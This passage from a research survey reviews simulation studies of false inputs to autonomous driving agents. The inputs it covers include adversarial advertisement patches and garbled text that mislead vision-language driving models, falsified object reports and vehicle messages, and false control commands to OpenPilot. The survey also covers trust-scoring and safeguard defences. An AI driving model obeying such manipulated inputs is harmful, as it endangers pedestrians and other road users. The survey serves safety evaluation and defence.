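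The difference between stopping and steering probably arises because the rules compare directions, and a car that stops on its route is still pointing the right way. To overrule a false stop, the agent would need independent evidence that the road is clear.

These rules also depend on a correct position. Wong and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not falsify satellite signals. If someone did, the rule that protects the car from a false image might lead the agent to compare a sound aim angle with a false target and then steer towards that target.

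### When the overrule hides the agent's own driving

A controller that overrules the driving agent can also make test results misleading when there is no attacker. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, examined Bench2Drive, a widely used set of CARLA tests for agents that drive from sensor data. Its standard controller calculates one angle towards the agent's own waypoints and another towards the next target on the route. It uses the route angle whenever it is smaller or the car has strayed too far from its intended course. In some scenarios, the controller used the route angle in more than half of all frames.

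The researchers switched off this substitution and tested two well-known agents again on ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, and it no longer completed any route successfully. VAD's score hardly changed, from 52.4 to 52.5. They also tested a car that ignored its sensors entirely, drove at a constant speed and steered towards the route targets. It scored 48.6, close to both agents' scores under the standard controller.

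If the controller steers by the route for much of the drive, false camera images will have little effect on the steering, and the agent will seem robust even if its network is easy to mislead. The sensor-blind car would be immune to false images but still unsafe. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also warn that the substitution can cancel a sharp swerve around an obstacle, because the angle towards the route target is usually shallower. Results are therefore much easier to interpret if researchers report both the network's chosen direction and the steering command that reached the car, as Wong and colleagues did.

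Sakhai and colleagues describe their version of NEAT as turning images directly into commands, whereas Wong and colleagues list NEAT as an agent that predicts waypoints. If Sakhai and colleagues' version had a similar rule, the rule may also have helped their weaving car recover its route. The published results don't show whether it did.

### Driving models that use language

Some recent agents are built on vision-language models, which take in images and text and can describe a scene in words. Ordinary image problems seem to have little effect on the best of them. According to *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a model trained partly on corrupted images scored 91.27 with clean images and an average of 90.78 across five kinds of corruption. A comparison model without that training lost only about one point. But these scores rate a planned path, so they do not show how errors build up over a drive, and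 the corruptions were not designed to cause a particular mistake.

Deliberately designed images had a much larger effect on three older models of this type. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD in CARLA, with altered advertisements beside a pedestrian crossing and along a highway. The models recommended accelerating towards a pedestrian at the crossing, or turning towards a concrete barrier on the highway, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% when the advertisements were normal.

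On average, a model also repeated the unsafe recommendation in six to eight sampled frames in a row, with half a second between samples. The error therefore lasted at least three seconds, during which a car approaching the crossing at 30 kilometres an hour would travel about 25 metres. The tracking program in the stop-sign experiment by Wang and colleagues could bridge a few missed detections, but it would help much less against an error this long.

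The models often failed to mention the pedestrian. LeapVAD did best, mentioning a pedestrian in 48.2% of frames with the altered advertisement, but it recommended accelerating in 68.4%. These figures add up to 116.6%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6% of the frames. In those frames, it may have detected the pedestrian and still chosen wrongly. Its output may also have contained a sentence saying that there were no pedestrians, which would have counted as a mention because the researchers searched for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing".

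Fernandez and colleagues measured the models' recommendations and did not measure collisions. A complete car might have an emergency braking system that overrules a recommendation to accelerate, just as the route rule overruled TCP's steering. The figures of 73.5% to 76.0% therefore measure how easily the models are misled, and the crash rate could be much lower.

Text is another input to these models that can be wrong. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which write out their reasoning and predict a path. It left the camera images unchanged and introduced small errors into the text input, like those faulty speech recognition might cause. The tests ran in a closed loop in AlpaSim, using 50 recorded scenes.

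The text errors disturbed the car's path in 72% of scenes with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. A path counted as disturbed if, for a sustained period, the car was clearly further from the reference path than in the same scene with clean text. Some of these cars collided, left the road or entered the wrong lane, but the percentages are not crash rates. Garbled text with a harmless meaning was more dangerous than cleanly written harmful instructions, which the models largely ignored.

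The model's written reasoning was a poor guide to what the car did. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that the reasoning sometimes changed when the car's path barely did, and that the path sometimes changed a great deal with almost no change in the reasoning. A researcher who checked only whether the explanation still made sense would therefore miss some cases where the car went the wrong way.

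## False reports of objects, from inside the car or from other vehicles

An autonomous car plans its driving using reports of nearby objects. These usually come from its own perception software, but a connected car may also use reports from other vehicles. Errors from either source have caused crashes in simulation, and the number of crashes depends heavily on the surrounding traffic and on what other evidence the car uses.

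### Why researchers test between perception and planning

As the stop-sign example showed, the planning software may receive the same false report whatever caused it. A researcher can therefore delete an approaching car from the object reports to test the effects of a blinded camera, a poorly trained detector or an intruder without simulating any of them.

False reports of objects can have odd causes. Nascimento and colleagues describe a case in which an insect on a car's rear camera made the surround-view software show a giant fly blocking the surroundings. Few engineers would think to test for this fault, but it is easy to simulate how a nonexistent obstacle affects planning.

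In this kind of test, the researchers must choose how often each error occurs and how long it lasts, and a real detector's errors may follow a different pattern. The test also can't be used on agents such as NEAT, which don't produce object reports. Nascimento and colleagues point out that some earlier tools calculated errors only for objects that were really in the scene, so they could delete or move a car but not add one that wasn't there.

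### Six errors at one junction

For the 2026 version of their study, Nascimento and colleagues simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights. They used the open-source driving simulator OpenDS rather than CARLA, and connected it to MATLAB, a numerical computing program that ran the car's controller and introduced the errors.

The car had to cross a one-way street while five vehicles with right of way approached from the left at up to 54 km/h. The controller predicted when the junction would be free, chose the nearest gap that the car could reach without speeding, and adjusted the car's speed to arrive in the middle of that gap. A run ended when the car crossed safely, hit another vehicle or stopped for good.

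In 8,695 runs the controller received normal object reports, which already contained some sensor error. In the other 9,661 the researchers added one of six errors:

- missed object: one of the crossing vehicles disappears from the report;
- blind region: every vehicle within a strip to the car's left disappears;
- phantom object: the report contains a vehicle that does not exist;
- angular drift: every position is rotated, as if someone had knocked the camera out of alignment;
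- linear drift: every vehicle appears nearer to the junction, or further from it, than it is;
- delay: the report describes the road as it was a fraction of a second earlier.

Adding errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of a collision,

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*), and so *p* = odds / (1 + odds)

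The study gives the odds of a collision in normal runs as 0.01, or one collision for every 100 safe crossings. That is a probability of 0.01 / 1.01, or about 1%. Multiplying the odds by 3.09 gives 0.0309, which raises the probability to 0.0309 / 1.0309, or about 3%.

These percentages are imprecise because the study rounds the odds of a collision in normal runs to two decimal places. A printed 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, which would put the chance of a collision in runs with errors anywhere between 1.5% and 4.4%. The study also prints a standard error and a test statistic for the same quantity, and these are consistent only with odds of about 0.013. The better estimate is therefore 1.3% in normal runs and 3.9% in runs with errors, or 26 additional collisions per 1,000 crossings instead of the 20 calculated from the rounded odds.

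The table applies the same calculation to each error.

| Error | Odds of a collision, relative to normal runs | Approximate chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 1 | 1.3% |
| Missed object | 5.20 | 6.3% |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 6.0% |
| Angular drift | 2.52 | 3.2% |
| Phantom object | 2.23 | 2.8% |
| Delay | 1.81 | 2.3% |
| Linear drift | 1.46 (not statistically significant) | 1.9% |

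The two errors that removed vehicles were the most dangerous, probably because the car has to give way at the junction and a missing vehicle can make an occupied stretch of road look like a gap.

The figure for phantom objects probably understates their harm. The study counts no accident when a car stops permanently for a vehicle that isn't there, because the car hasn't hit anything. All the other vehicles were on the cross street, so none could rear-end a car that braked for a phantom. Nascimento and colleagues suggest later studies also count failed crossings.

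The figure for delay combines two very different results. A delay of about 0.3 seconds had no clear effect, but one of about 0.6 seconds tripled the odds. A vehicle at 54 km/h travels about nine metres in 0.6 seconds.

### How often the errors occurred

The factor of 3.09 is an average over runs with very different amounts of error, including many with none. The researchers gave each error a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. In half the conditions, the software drew at random in every cycle, so the error came and went. In the other half, it drew once at the start, so the error either lasted the whole run or never appeared.

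The five probabilities average 18%, so about four in five runs in the conditions with a lasting error contained no added error, although the study counts them among the runs with errors. The odds of a collision in these conditions were 3.86 times normal, which corresponds to a probability of about 4.8%. If the error-free runs crashed at the normal rate of 1.3%, the runs in which the error occurred must have crashed about 20% of the time. A lasting error was therefore much more dangerous than the odds ratio of 3.86 suggests.

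The odds of a collision also rose with the probability of an error. They showed no clear change at 1% or 5%, but at 50% they were 8.53 times normal, and about one run in ten had a collision. This pattern is good evidence that the errors caused the extra collisions.

The evidence on distance is weaker. The average minimum distance between the car and another vehicle fell from 8.62 metres in normal runs to 7.02 metres in runs with errors. But the reduction hardly depended on how often errors occurred. It was 1.62 metres at an error probability of 1% and 1.52 metres at 25%.

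The problem is clearer with the lasting errors, where the average distance fell by 1.73 metres. If only 18% of the runs contained an error and the rest were normal, the average distance in the affected runs would have had to fall by about 9.5 metres. That is impossible, because the starting average was only 8.62 metres. Something besides the errors must have differed between the two sets of runs. Perhaps the extra software changed the timing of the simulation, which ran in real time on a laptop.

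Linear drift may have had little effect on either collision counts or average distance. It reduced the average distance by 1.52 metres, which is no more than the reduction in conditions where errors were rare, so it may not be an example of the distance measure showing a danger that collision counts missed.

### Why falsifying the third car seemed to make driving safer

The effect of a missed or phantom object depended on which crossing vehicle the researchers targeted. The odds of a collision were 6.09 times normal when they targeted the first car and 5.00 times normal when they targeted the second. When they targeted the third, the odds fell to 0.24 times normal, so the false reports seemed to prevent collisions.

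This could happen because the controller was choosing between gaps. A false report about the third car might, by chance, make the controller reject a tight gap and take a safer one.

Chance may also have contributed. The published figures imply only about three collisions in nearly 1,000 runs, where the normal rate would produce about 12. No error occurred in roughly 40% of the runs, and those runs alone should have produced about five collisions. The researchers also compared 17 settings with normal driving, so one unusually low result is not very surprising.

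Whatever explains the result for the third car in this traffic, Nascimento and colleagues say that different starting speeds or positions would probably change it. The effect of angular drift probably depends on the traffic too. Rotating the reported positions by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, the largest increase for any setting, but rotating them to the left had no clear effect. If traffic came from the right, the dangerous direction might well be reversed.

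The study therefore shows that errors in object reports can cause collisions, and it gives a reasonable ranking of those errors for one junction and one simple controller. An engineer could not use its figure of 5.20 for missed objects to estimate the risk on a motorway, or in a car whose software keeps tracking a vehicle after one report omits it.

### How vehicles share what they detect

A lorry can hide a cyclist from one car but not from another across the junction. If the second car reports the cyclist, the first can slow down before its own sensors detect the cyclist. Engineers call this shared, collaborative or cooperative perception.

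European standards define several messages that vehicles can send each other. A vehicle uses one to report its own position, speed and heading, another to list the objects its sensors have detected, and a third to warn of hazards such as emergency braking. North American vehicles report their own movement in a similar message, the basic safety message. In research systems, vehicles may also exchange raw sensor data or features, which are the intermediate values a neural network calculates before it identifies objects.

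False messages between vehicles cause much the same errors as those at the simulated junction. A vehicle that reports a false position appears in the wrong place, and an old message sent again describes the road as it was. A message about a vehicle that does not exist creates what researchers usually call a ghost vehicle. In a Sybil attack, one sender uses several identities to appear to be a group of vehicles.

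*Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) combines CARLA with SUMO, which simulates traffic, and Artery, which simulates communication between vehicles. The framework can generate false positions and ghost vehicles, but the published results cover only the effect of altered lidar data on an object detector. In the main comparison, the detector's accuracy fell to between 73% and 92% of its normal value. No car drove on the altered data, so the study is not evidence that ghost vehicles cause crashes.

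### False messages in simulated traffic

*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* examines how false messages affect traffic in a simulated hour with 1,870 vehicles. Of these, 374 sent false messages and 150 others adjusted their speed in response to messages they received. The researchers ran the hour once with only true messages, once for each of nine groups of falsehoods, and once with all nine groups.

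There were 66 collisions in the normal hour, 105 with false speeds, and 76 with false identities and ghost vehicles. The other groups of falsehoods had between 60 and 75, so some had fewer collisions than normal. Each kind was run only once, so chance could explain most of these differences. If collisions occurred independently at an average of 66 an hour, totals between about 50 and 82 would be unremarkable, and only the total for false speeds is clearly outside that range.

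Of those 105 collisions, 17 involved a vehicle that was acting on a false message at the time. In one, a stationary vehicle reported a speed of about 166 km/h, and the vehicle behind accelerated and hit it at about 24 km/h. The cars in this simulation had no camera or radar, which would normally have shown that the vehicle ahead was stationary. The researchers had also switched off the simulator's own check for a safe following speed while a message was controlling the car. The experiment therefore shows what happens when cars act on messages without checking them, and provides much less evidence about cars that also use their own sensors. The simulated traffic was also far more dangerous than real traffic even in the normal hour, which had 66 collisions among 1,870 vehicles.

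In the study, a false message also affected a vehicle indirectly. A stationary vehicle falsely reported that it was accelerating, and the car receiving the message began to move. That car then truthfully reported its own movement, and a third vehicle accelerated in response. The third vehicle had acted only on true messages, so checking them for false content would have found nothing wrong.

Ukkusuri, Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs)*, found a similar knock-on effect using CARLA and a traffic simulator. They recorded genuine emergency-braking warnings and replayed them when a connected car later drove along the same road. The car braked abruptly although nothing was in its way, and the disturbance spread to the nine simulated human drivers behind it. This was a demonstration of the simulator, and the researchers leave validation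 over repeated runs to future work. The published results include changes in speed and acceleration but no collision count.

### When the receiving car has its own sensors

A car with its own sensors can still be misled, because shared perception may combine evidence from several vehicles before detecting any objects. If a neural network merges features from two vehicles, the receiving car gets one list of objects and may have no separate list from its own sensors to compare it with.

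Early research on collaborative perception focused on what the receiving car detected. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, reported that over 86% of their attacks succeeded in simulated scenarios. In later work, the lead researcher wrote that these tests covered a single moment and did not follow the effects on driving, so the 86% should not be read as a crash rate.

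*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) includes closed-loop tests in CARLA. One vehicle shared false features that changed the apparent position of a real vehicle nearby. The receiving car combined these features with its own lidar data, tracked the nearby vehicle, predicted its path and controlled its own speed.

In the first set of tests, interference made a vehicle in the next lane seem to be moving into the car's path. The car braked unnecessarily on 9 of 12 roads, all of which it had driven without trouble when nobody interfered. On average it lost 52% of its speed within a second. In the second set, interference made a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane seem to be out of the way. The car braked late in 4 of 10 runs, leaving less than 1.5 seconds before a collision instead of 2.6. In the worst case only 0.1 seconds remained, too little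 to stop.

These tests are better evidence than the traffic study of danger to a car with sensors, but they are small. With 4 late responses in 10 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The car was also travelling at only about 22 km/h in the examples the researchers describe, and it shared data with just one other vehicle. A third, honest vehicle might have helped correct the error.

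Cars can also share information in sentences, for example by warning that a pedestrian is about to cross from the right. *SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 32 closed-loop CARLA scenarios, each with four connected cars driven by language models. It used the driving score described earlier, which combines route completion with penalties for collisions and offences.

| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Collisions with vehicles |
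|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 34.72 | 55.71% | 1.04 |
| Honest sharing | 55.94 | 72.07% | 0.51 |
| False content | 30.31 | 42.63% | 0.55 |

Honest sharing greatly improved the driving score, and false content cancelled the improvement. The score fell mainly because the cars completed less of their routes. They hit other vehicles only slightly more often than with honest sharing, and about half as often as cars that shared nothing. A reader who saw only the driving score might wrongly conclude that false messages had caused many more crashes. Delayed and repeated messages lowered the score less, to 42.30, which was still above the score for cars that shared nothing.

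### Trust scores for other vehicles

A vehicle with valid credentials can still send false reports, so researchers have proposed judging senders by their record. The receiving car compares each report with what other vehicles observe, raises or lowers the sender's trust score, and gives less weight to reports from senders with low scores.

An early example is *TruPercept* (2019), in which vehicles evaluate one another's detections. In one experiment, a vehicle reported objects truthfully for 50 frames and then also reported a vehicle that did not exist. Its trust score fell from 0.81 to 0.15 over the next 50 frames, while the scores of honest vehicles stayed the same. But the test repeated a single frame 100 times, so the false object never moved and honest vehicles never made new mistakes. The system also ignored evaluations more than 50 frames old, so by the end it had discarded the vehicle's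 record of truthful reports, which made the false report easier to detect.

In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) treat trust as a probability and update it with new evidence. Their method also estimates what each sender can see, since a vehicle shouldn't lose trust for failing to report something behind a wall. They tested it in CARLA and found that it improved the combined picture of the road when some senders were hostile.

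Scores of this kind have a weakness when a sender is truthful about nearly everything. Suppose a car counts how often other vehicles confirm a sender's reports (*α*) and how often they contradict them (*β*), with both counts starting at 1. A common formula for trust is

trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

If the sender reports 20 real vehicles and one ghost in each of ten rounds, *α* reaches 201 and *β* reaches 11. Its trust score is then 201 / 212, or about 0.95, although it has reported a ghost in every round. After 100 rounds the score is still about 0.95, because true reports accumulate along with the false ones.

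Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, address this by keeping a separate score for each suspicious object. In the example, the score for the ghost alone would be 1 / 12, or about 0.08. The sender's overall trust cannot exceed its lowest score for any object under examination, so the 200 true reports no longer keep it high.

Penalising every mistake in this way would soon make the system distrust honest vehicles too. Liu and colleagues therefore open a separate score only when disagreement about an object persists and the object is close to at least one of the vehicles. In their data, most honest errors were brief and most false boxes lay more than 50 metres away. They also exclude a sender's own reports from the evidence used to judge that sender.

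On a set of simulated scenes, the new method's AUC was up to 0.427 higher than MATE's. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen honest sender above a randomly chosen dishonest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. MATE therefore scored at most 0.573 in the case with the largest improvement. Liu and colleagues also used CARLA to illustrate the danger of a single false report. They removed an oncoming vehicle from a car's list of obstacles, and the car hit that vehicle while turning left across traffic. They present this as one example and do not estimate how often such a crash would happen.

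The 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues also show that an overall trust score may barely change when a vehicle reports one false object. In recorded scenes, the average score one method gave the dishonest vehicle fell only from 0.509 to 0.494. MATE flagged at most 5% of the false data at a setting that also flagged 5% of honest data, which is no better than chance. The researchers' own check, which focuses on objects relevant to the car's next move, detected the false report in all 22 CARLA runs. Because they designed both the attack and the check, this result is weak evidence that the check would detect other false reports.

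Gao and colleagues measured how excluding senders with bad trust scores affects driving. Their system used language models to check each message for harmful content and compare it with the receiving car's own observations, other vehicles' messages and earlier messages. With false content, excluding these senders raised the driving score from 30.31 to 51.27, close to the 55.94 for honest sharing. The system was much worse at identifying delayed or repeated messages, and excluding suspected senders in those cases raised the driving score by only about four points.

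The simulator waited for the language models to finish, but traffic on a real road would keep moving. The version that produced these results took about one second to judge the messages, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time. None of the models tested in 2025 met the researchers' limit of half a second, though faster models may since have reduced the problem.

Trust scores also depend on more than one vehicle seeing the same area. If only one vehicle can see behind a parked lorry, no other vehicle can confirm or contradict its report, yet this is where shared perception is most useful. A sender with several false identities can also appear to confirm its own reports. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that comparing senders with the majority is vulnerable to this, so their system also compares each sender with the receiving car's own observations.

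Excluding senders with low trust can reduce detection accuracy even when every sender is honest. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (2026) found that corrupting one vehicle's data reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points, because other vehicles saw the same objects. Two methods that excluded senders with low trust reduced it by 13 to 21 points, mostly by discarding useful information from honest vehicles. The corruption was not designed to cause a particular mistake, so exclusion might be more worthwhile against a targeted falsehood.

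In the same study, a trust score based on comparison with roadside sensors had an AUC of 0.785, compared with 0.685 for a score based on the receiving car's own view. When the receiving car misjudged its own position, the AUC of the score based on its own view fell to 0.651, while that of the roadside score did not change. Objects that nearby cars report correctly then appear to be in the wrong place, and the receiving car may distrust those reports because of its own error.

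## False control commands: what happened to the simulated car

Part of the driving agent still has to process a false image or object report, and it sometimes corrects the error. For example, TCP's route rule did so when a pattern on the road misled its network. A false control command arrives after the agent has finished processing, so only three things can still prevent a crash: a command gate (which checks commands just before they reach the vehicle), the vehicle's own limits and emergency systems, or a driver.

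False commands, however, leave perception intact. An emergency braking system that still detects the car ahead can brake regardless of the throttle command, which makes a large difference.

### Why the same command can be safe or dangerous

Hard braking delays a car slightly on an empty road, but may cause a collision if a lorry is close behind. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the lorry needs a gap at least as long as the distance it travels before its driver brakes. At 100 km/h, with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, that is about 70 metres.

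An engineer therefore can't judge a command by its value alone. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) addresses this by applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, to OpenPilot. An engineer using STPA first lists the accidents to prevent, then the hazards (states of the car that could lead to those accidents), and then the commands that could cause those hazards. A command can be unsafe in four ways: it is missing when the car needs it, as when the car fails to brake; it is present when the car doesn't need it, as when the car brakes unnecessarily; it is badly timed; or it lasts too long or ends too soon.

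To describe the car's state, Rubaiyat and colleagues used its speed relative to the vehicle ahead and its headway time:

headway time = distance to the vehicle ahead / own speed

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind another, has a headway of two seconds. The researchers put the safe minimum at roughly two to three seconds. The table shows how they judged three possible actions.

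| Headway | Is the car closing in? | Braking | Not braking | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | Safe | Hazard | Hazard |
| Too short | No | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Long enough | Yes | Safe | Hazard | Hazard |
| Long enough | No | Hazard | Safe | Safe |

The verdicts apply only to the present moment. If a car's headway is too short but it isn't closing in on the car ahead, accelerating will soon make it close in, and the same command then becomes hazardous.

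The table also includes only the vehicle ahead. Its last row lists braking as a hazard, whether or not anyone is following, because the car might stop for no reason. An engineer would have to add the headway and relative speed of the vehicle behind to distinguish braking on an empty road from braking in front of a lorry.

### False commands to OpenPilot

Zhou and colleagues used this kind of analysis in their 2022 study, the main early test of false commands. They ran OpenPilot 0.8.9 in CARLA 0.9.11, with the car driving at 60 miles per hour toward a slower vehicle. The vehicle ahead held one of two steady speeds, slowed down or sped up, and it started at one of three distances. With six kinds of false command and 20 repetitions of each combination, this came to 1,440 runs of up to 50 seconds.

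A hazard occurred in 1,201 runs (83.4%) and an accident in 641 (44.5%). OpenPilot gave an alert in only four runs, and its forward collision warning never came on. Without interference, there were two alerts and no hazards or accidents. In a larger comparison set of 14,400 runs with random timing, hazards occurred in 39.8%, accidents in 22.9% and alerts in 22.6%. The two sets differed in more than timing, so timing can't explain the whole gap.

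The results varied greatly between commands, each of which had 240 runs.

| False command | Hazards | Accidents | Average time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 160 | 160 | 5.0 s |
| Brake | 231 | 0 | 2.8 s |
| Steer left | 90 | 1 | 1.3 s |
| Steer right | 240 | 240 | 1.4 s |
| Accelerate and steer | 240 | 240 | 1.5 s |
| Brake and steer | 240 | 0 | 2.8 s |

False commands to steer right caused 240 accidents, while those to steer left caused only one. The road curved left and the car started in a lane near the right-hand guardrail, so a different road could have reversed the result. False braking caused many hazards but no accidents, probably because the scenarios included a vehicle ahead but none close behind. The accident counts therefore depend heavily on what was near the car.

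The 83.4% also applies only once someone controls the commands, and Zhou and colleagues left out emergency braking as well as OpenPilot's hardware checks.

### What the simulated driver prevented

The simulation included a driver who acted 2.5 seconds after an alert or anything unusual. In the 1,440 runs above, this driver prevented only one hazard. In a second set of 1,440 runs, the false commands were stronger and the driver noticed many more of them.

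The published changes for the second set imply that, without the driver, 1,387 runs would have ended in a hazard and 894 in an accident. With the driver, 1,104 ended in a hazard and 792 in an accident. The driver prevented 511 hazards but created 228 new ones, so the net improvement in hazards was modest.

False acceleration shows how this happened. Without the driver, all 240 runs would have ended in an accident. The driver prevented 200 of these accidents, which should have left 40, but the final total was 120. The other 80 runs must therefore have ended in a different accident. Zhou and colleagues explain that a car braking hard to avoid the vehicle ahead may stop in its lane and be hit from behind, or may hit something at the kerb. When the false command combined braking with steering, the driver's reaction led to 17 accidents that would not otherwise have happened. The driver prevented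 none of the steering hazards.

Only one hazard was prevented in the first set, but this is weaker evidence about real drivers than it seems, because the simulated driver responded to alerts, unusually strong commands and speeding, but not to a shrinking gap or an approaching lane line. During false acceleration, the hazard came after five seconds on average, so someone watching the road would have had a fair chance of noticing the car ahead getting closer.

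### Later tests of OpenPilot's safeguards

Two later studies added some of the missing safeguards. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) used the same versions of OpenPilot and CARLA, with emergency braking, limits on commands, and a driver who also reacted to an unsafe following distance. The emergency braking relied on time to collision:

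time to collision = distance to the vehicle ahead / closing speed

As this time fell, the system first warned the driver and then braked in stages.

In 1,000 runs with false acceleration commands, the safeguards prevented 79.7% of hazards. With emergency braking switched off, they prevented only 18.1%. In tests with false camera images, the safeguards prevented 17.4% of hazards when emergency braking used the same falsified camera as OpenPilot, and 51.3% when it used an independent camera. Emergency braking worked well against false commands because it still had accurate information about the road, but it did almost nothing when that information was falsified.

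In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues tested a newer version, OpenPilot 0.9.7, in a different simulator, MetaDrive. They falsified the distance to the car ahead, the sharpness of OpenPilot's planned turn, or both. Both values are outputs of perception, but falsifying the turn is close to falsifying a steering command. Without safeguards, every run ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each combination of safeguards prevented, based on about 120 runs in each case.

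| Safeguards | False distance | False turn | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Emergency braking with the false data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

Emergency braking prevented about 40% of the accidents that false steering commands would otherwise have caused, even though it isn't designed to keep a car in its lane. The car was speeding towards the vehicle ahead, so the system sometimes stopped it before it left the lane.

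When both values were false, the driver alone prevented more accidents than the driver combined with the other safeguards. Chen and colleagues think this happened because emergency braking took priority over the driver's steering. That can't be the whole explanation, because the driver and command limits together prevented only 38.3% of accidents, and adding emergency braking improved the result. The command limits may have interfered with the driver, but the published results don't show how.

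OpenPilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs even without false data, and 10 of these crashes happened when the vehicle ahead suddenly braked to a stop.

Research on OpenPilot has continued to focus on perception. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), for example, uses it in CARLA to study errors in recognising lanes. Of these studies, only the 2023 one tests emergency braking against false commands, so the 79.7% figure comes from a single simulated setup.

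### False positions and late messages in a rule-based planner

A planner given a false position can also produce a dangerous path, which the control program then follows correctly. *Analysing Adversarial Threats to Rule-Based Local-Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with OpenPlanner 2.5, which is used on a driverless shuttle in Europe.

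OpenPlanner draws several parallel paths along the road, gives each a cost and chooses the cheapest. The cost is a weighted sum of five parts:

*C* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*C*<sub>centre</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*C*<sub>change</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*C*<sub>ahead</sub> + *w*<sub>4</sub>*C*<sub>side</sub> + *w*<sub>5</sub>*C*<sub>view</sub>

The parts penalise leaving the central path, switching paths, collision risk ahead, collision risk to the side, and poor visibility. Each weight *w* sets how much its part counts. If the car's reported position is wrong, the planner calculates the collision risks from the wrong place. It may then choose a path that passes too close to another vehicle, or brake because every path looks blocked.

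The researchers simulated a car overtaking a slower vehicle, at no more than 6 metres per second (about 22 km/h). They ran the manoeuvre 300 times normally and 100 times for each of nine changes to the position data.

| Position data | Completed safely | Collision | Emergency braking in the passing lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 51.6% | 4.6% | 19% |
| Small sideways error | 24% | 24% | 34% |
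| Medium sideways error | 2% | 5% | 81% |
| Sideways error of about 1 m | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Small error along the road | 24% | 23% | 30% |
| Medium error along the road | 5% | 58% | 25% |
| Error of about 1 m along the road | 0% | 34% | 51% |
| 0.3 s late | 51% | 20% | 16% |
| 0.6 s late | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| 1.0 s late | 29% | 41% | 14% |

The small errors, which the researchers estimated at only about 20 to 25 centimetres, halved the success rate. Larger sideways errors caused fewer collisions, but this was hardly an improvement, because the car usually braked in the passing lane instead, which on this road was the lane for oncoming traffic, and often got stuck there.

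The planner completed only about half of the normal runs safely, and Roberts and colleagues describe it as still in development. The results are therefore poor evidence of how often a mature planner would fail, although the fall from 51.6% to zero is too large to be chance.

The effect of short delays is harder to judge. Roberts and colleagues conclude that delays of up to 0.6 seconds had little impact, and the success rate supports this, but the collision rate rose from 4.6% in normal runs to about 20%. The published categories for the normal runs add up to only 89.8%. If the missing runs were successes, short delays made collisions about four times as common, but if they were collisions, the normal rate was about 15% and short delays may have made little difference.

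### Needless stopping

In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, false braking led to a hazard after 2.8 seconds on average. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react would have only 0.3 seconds left to correct the braking. But the 2.8 seconds may not be the time the car took to stop. Stopping from 60 miles per hour that quickly would require braking about as hard as a car can, so either the car had already slowed down or the software recorded the hazard before the car stopped.

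The drivers behind may have even less time. In *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats*, Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated one car making a forced emergency stop on a 70-mile-per-hour motorway that carried 1,800 vehicles an hour in each lane. The car and six vehicles behind it crashed. At that traffic flow, vehicles in a lane pass a given point two seconds apart on average, less than the 2.5-second reaction time.

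The chain of collisions is believable, but the study probably exaggerates the injuries, which it estimates from each vehicle's change in speed on impact. The first vehicle hit the stationary car at 92 km/h, and the study lists a change of 92 km/h for both vehicles and a 66% chance of death in the stopped car. By the study's formula, the two changes should add up to 92 km/h. Two cars of equal weight would each change speed by 46 km/h, which the study's thresholds class as a moderate impact instead of a severe one.

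### Failure to stop

A car can also crash because its brake command is wrong or missing when it needs to stop. Berdich and Groza (2024), in *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Controls and Emergency Braking Systems*, simulated a child running into the road from between parked cars. They replaced some braking signals with random values to represent an intrusion detector that misses some false messages. The car hit the child at 30 to 55 km/h, depending on how many false values got through. Repeating old braking signals caused no collision, so a wrong value could be worse than an outdated one. A plausibility check on the braking signal prevented all the collisions that random values had caused.

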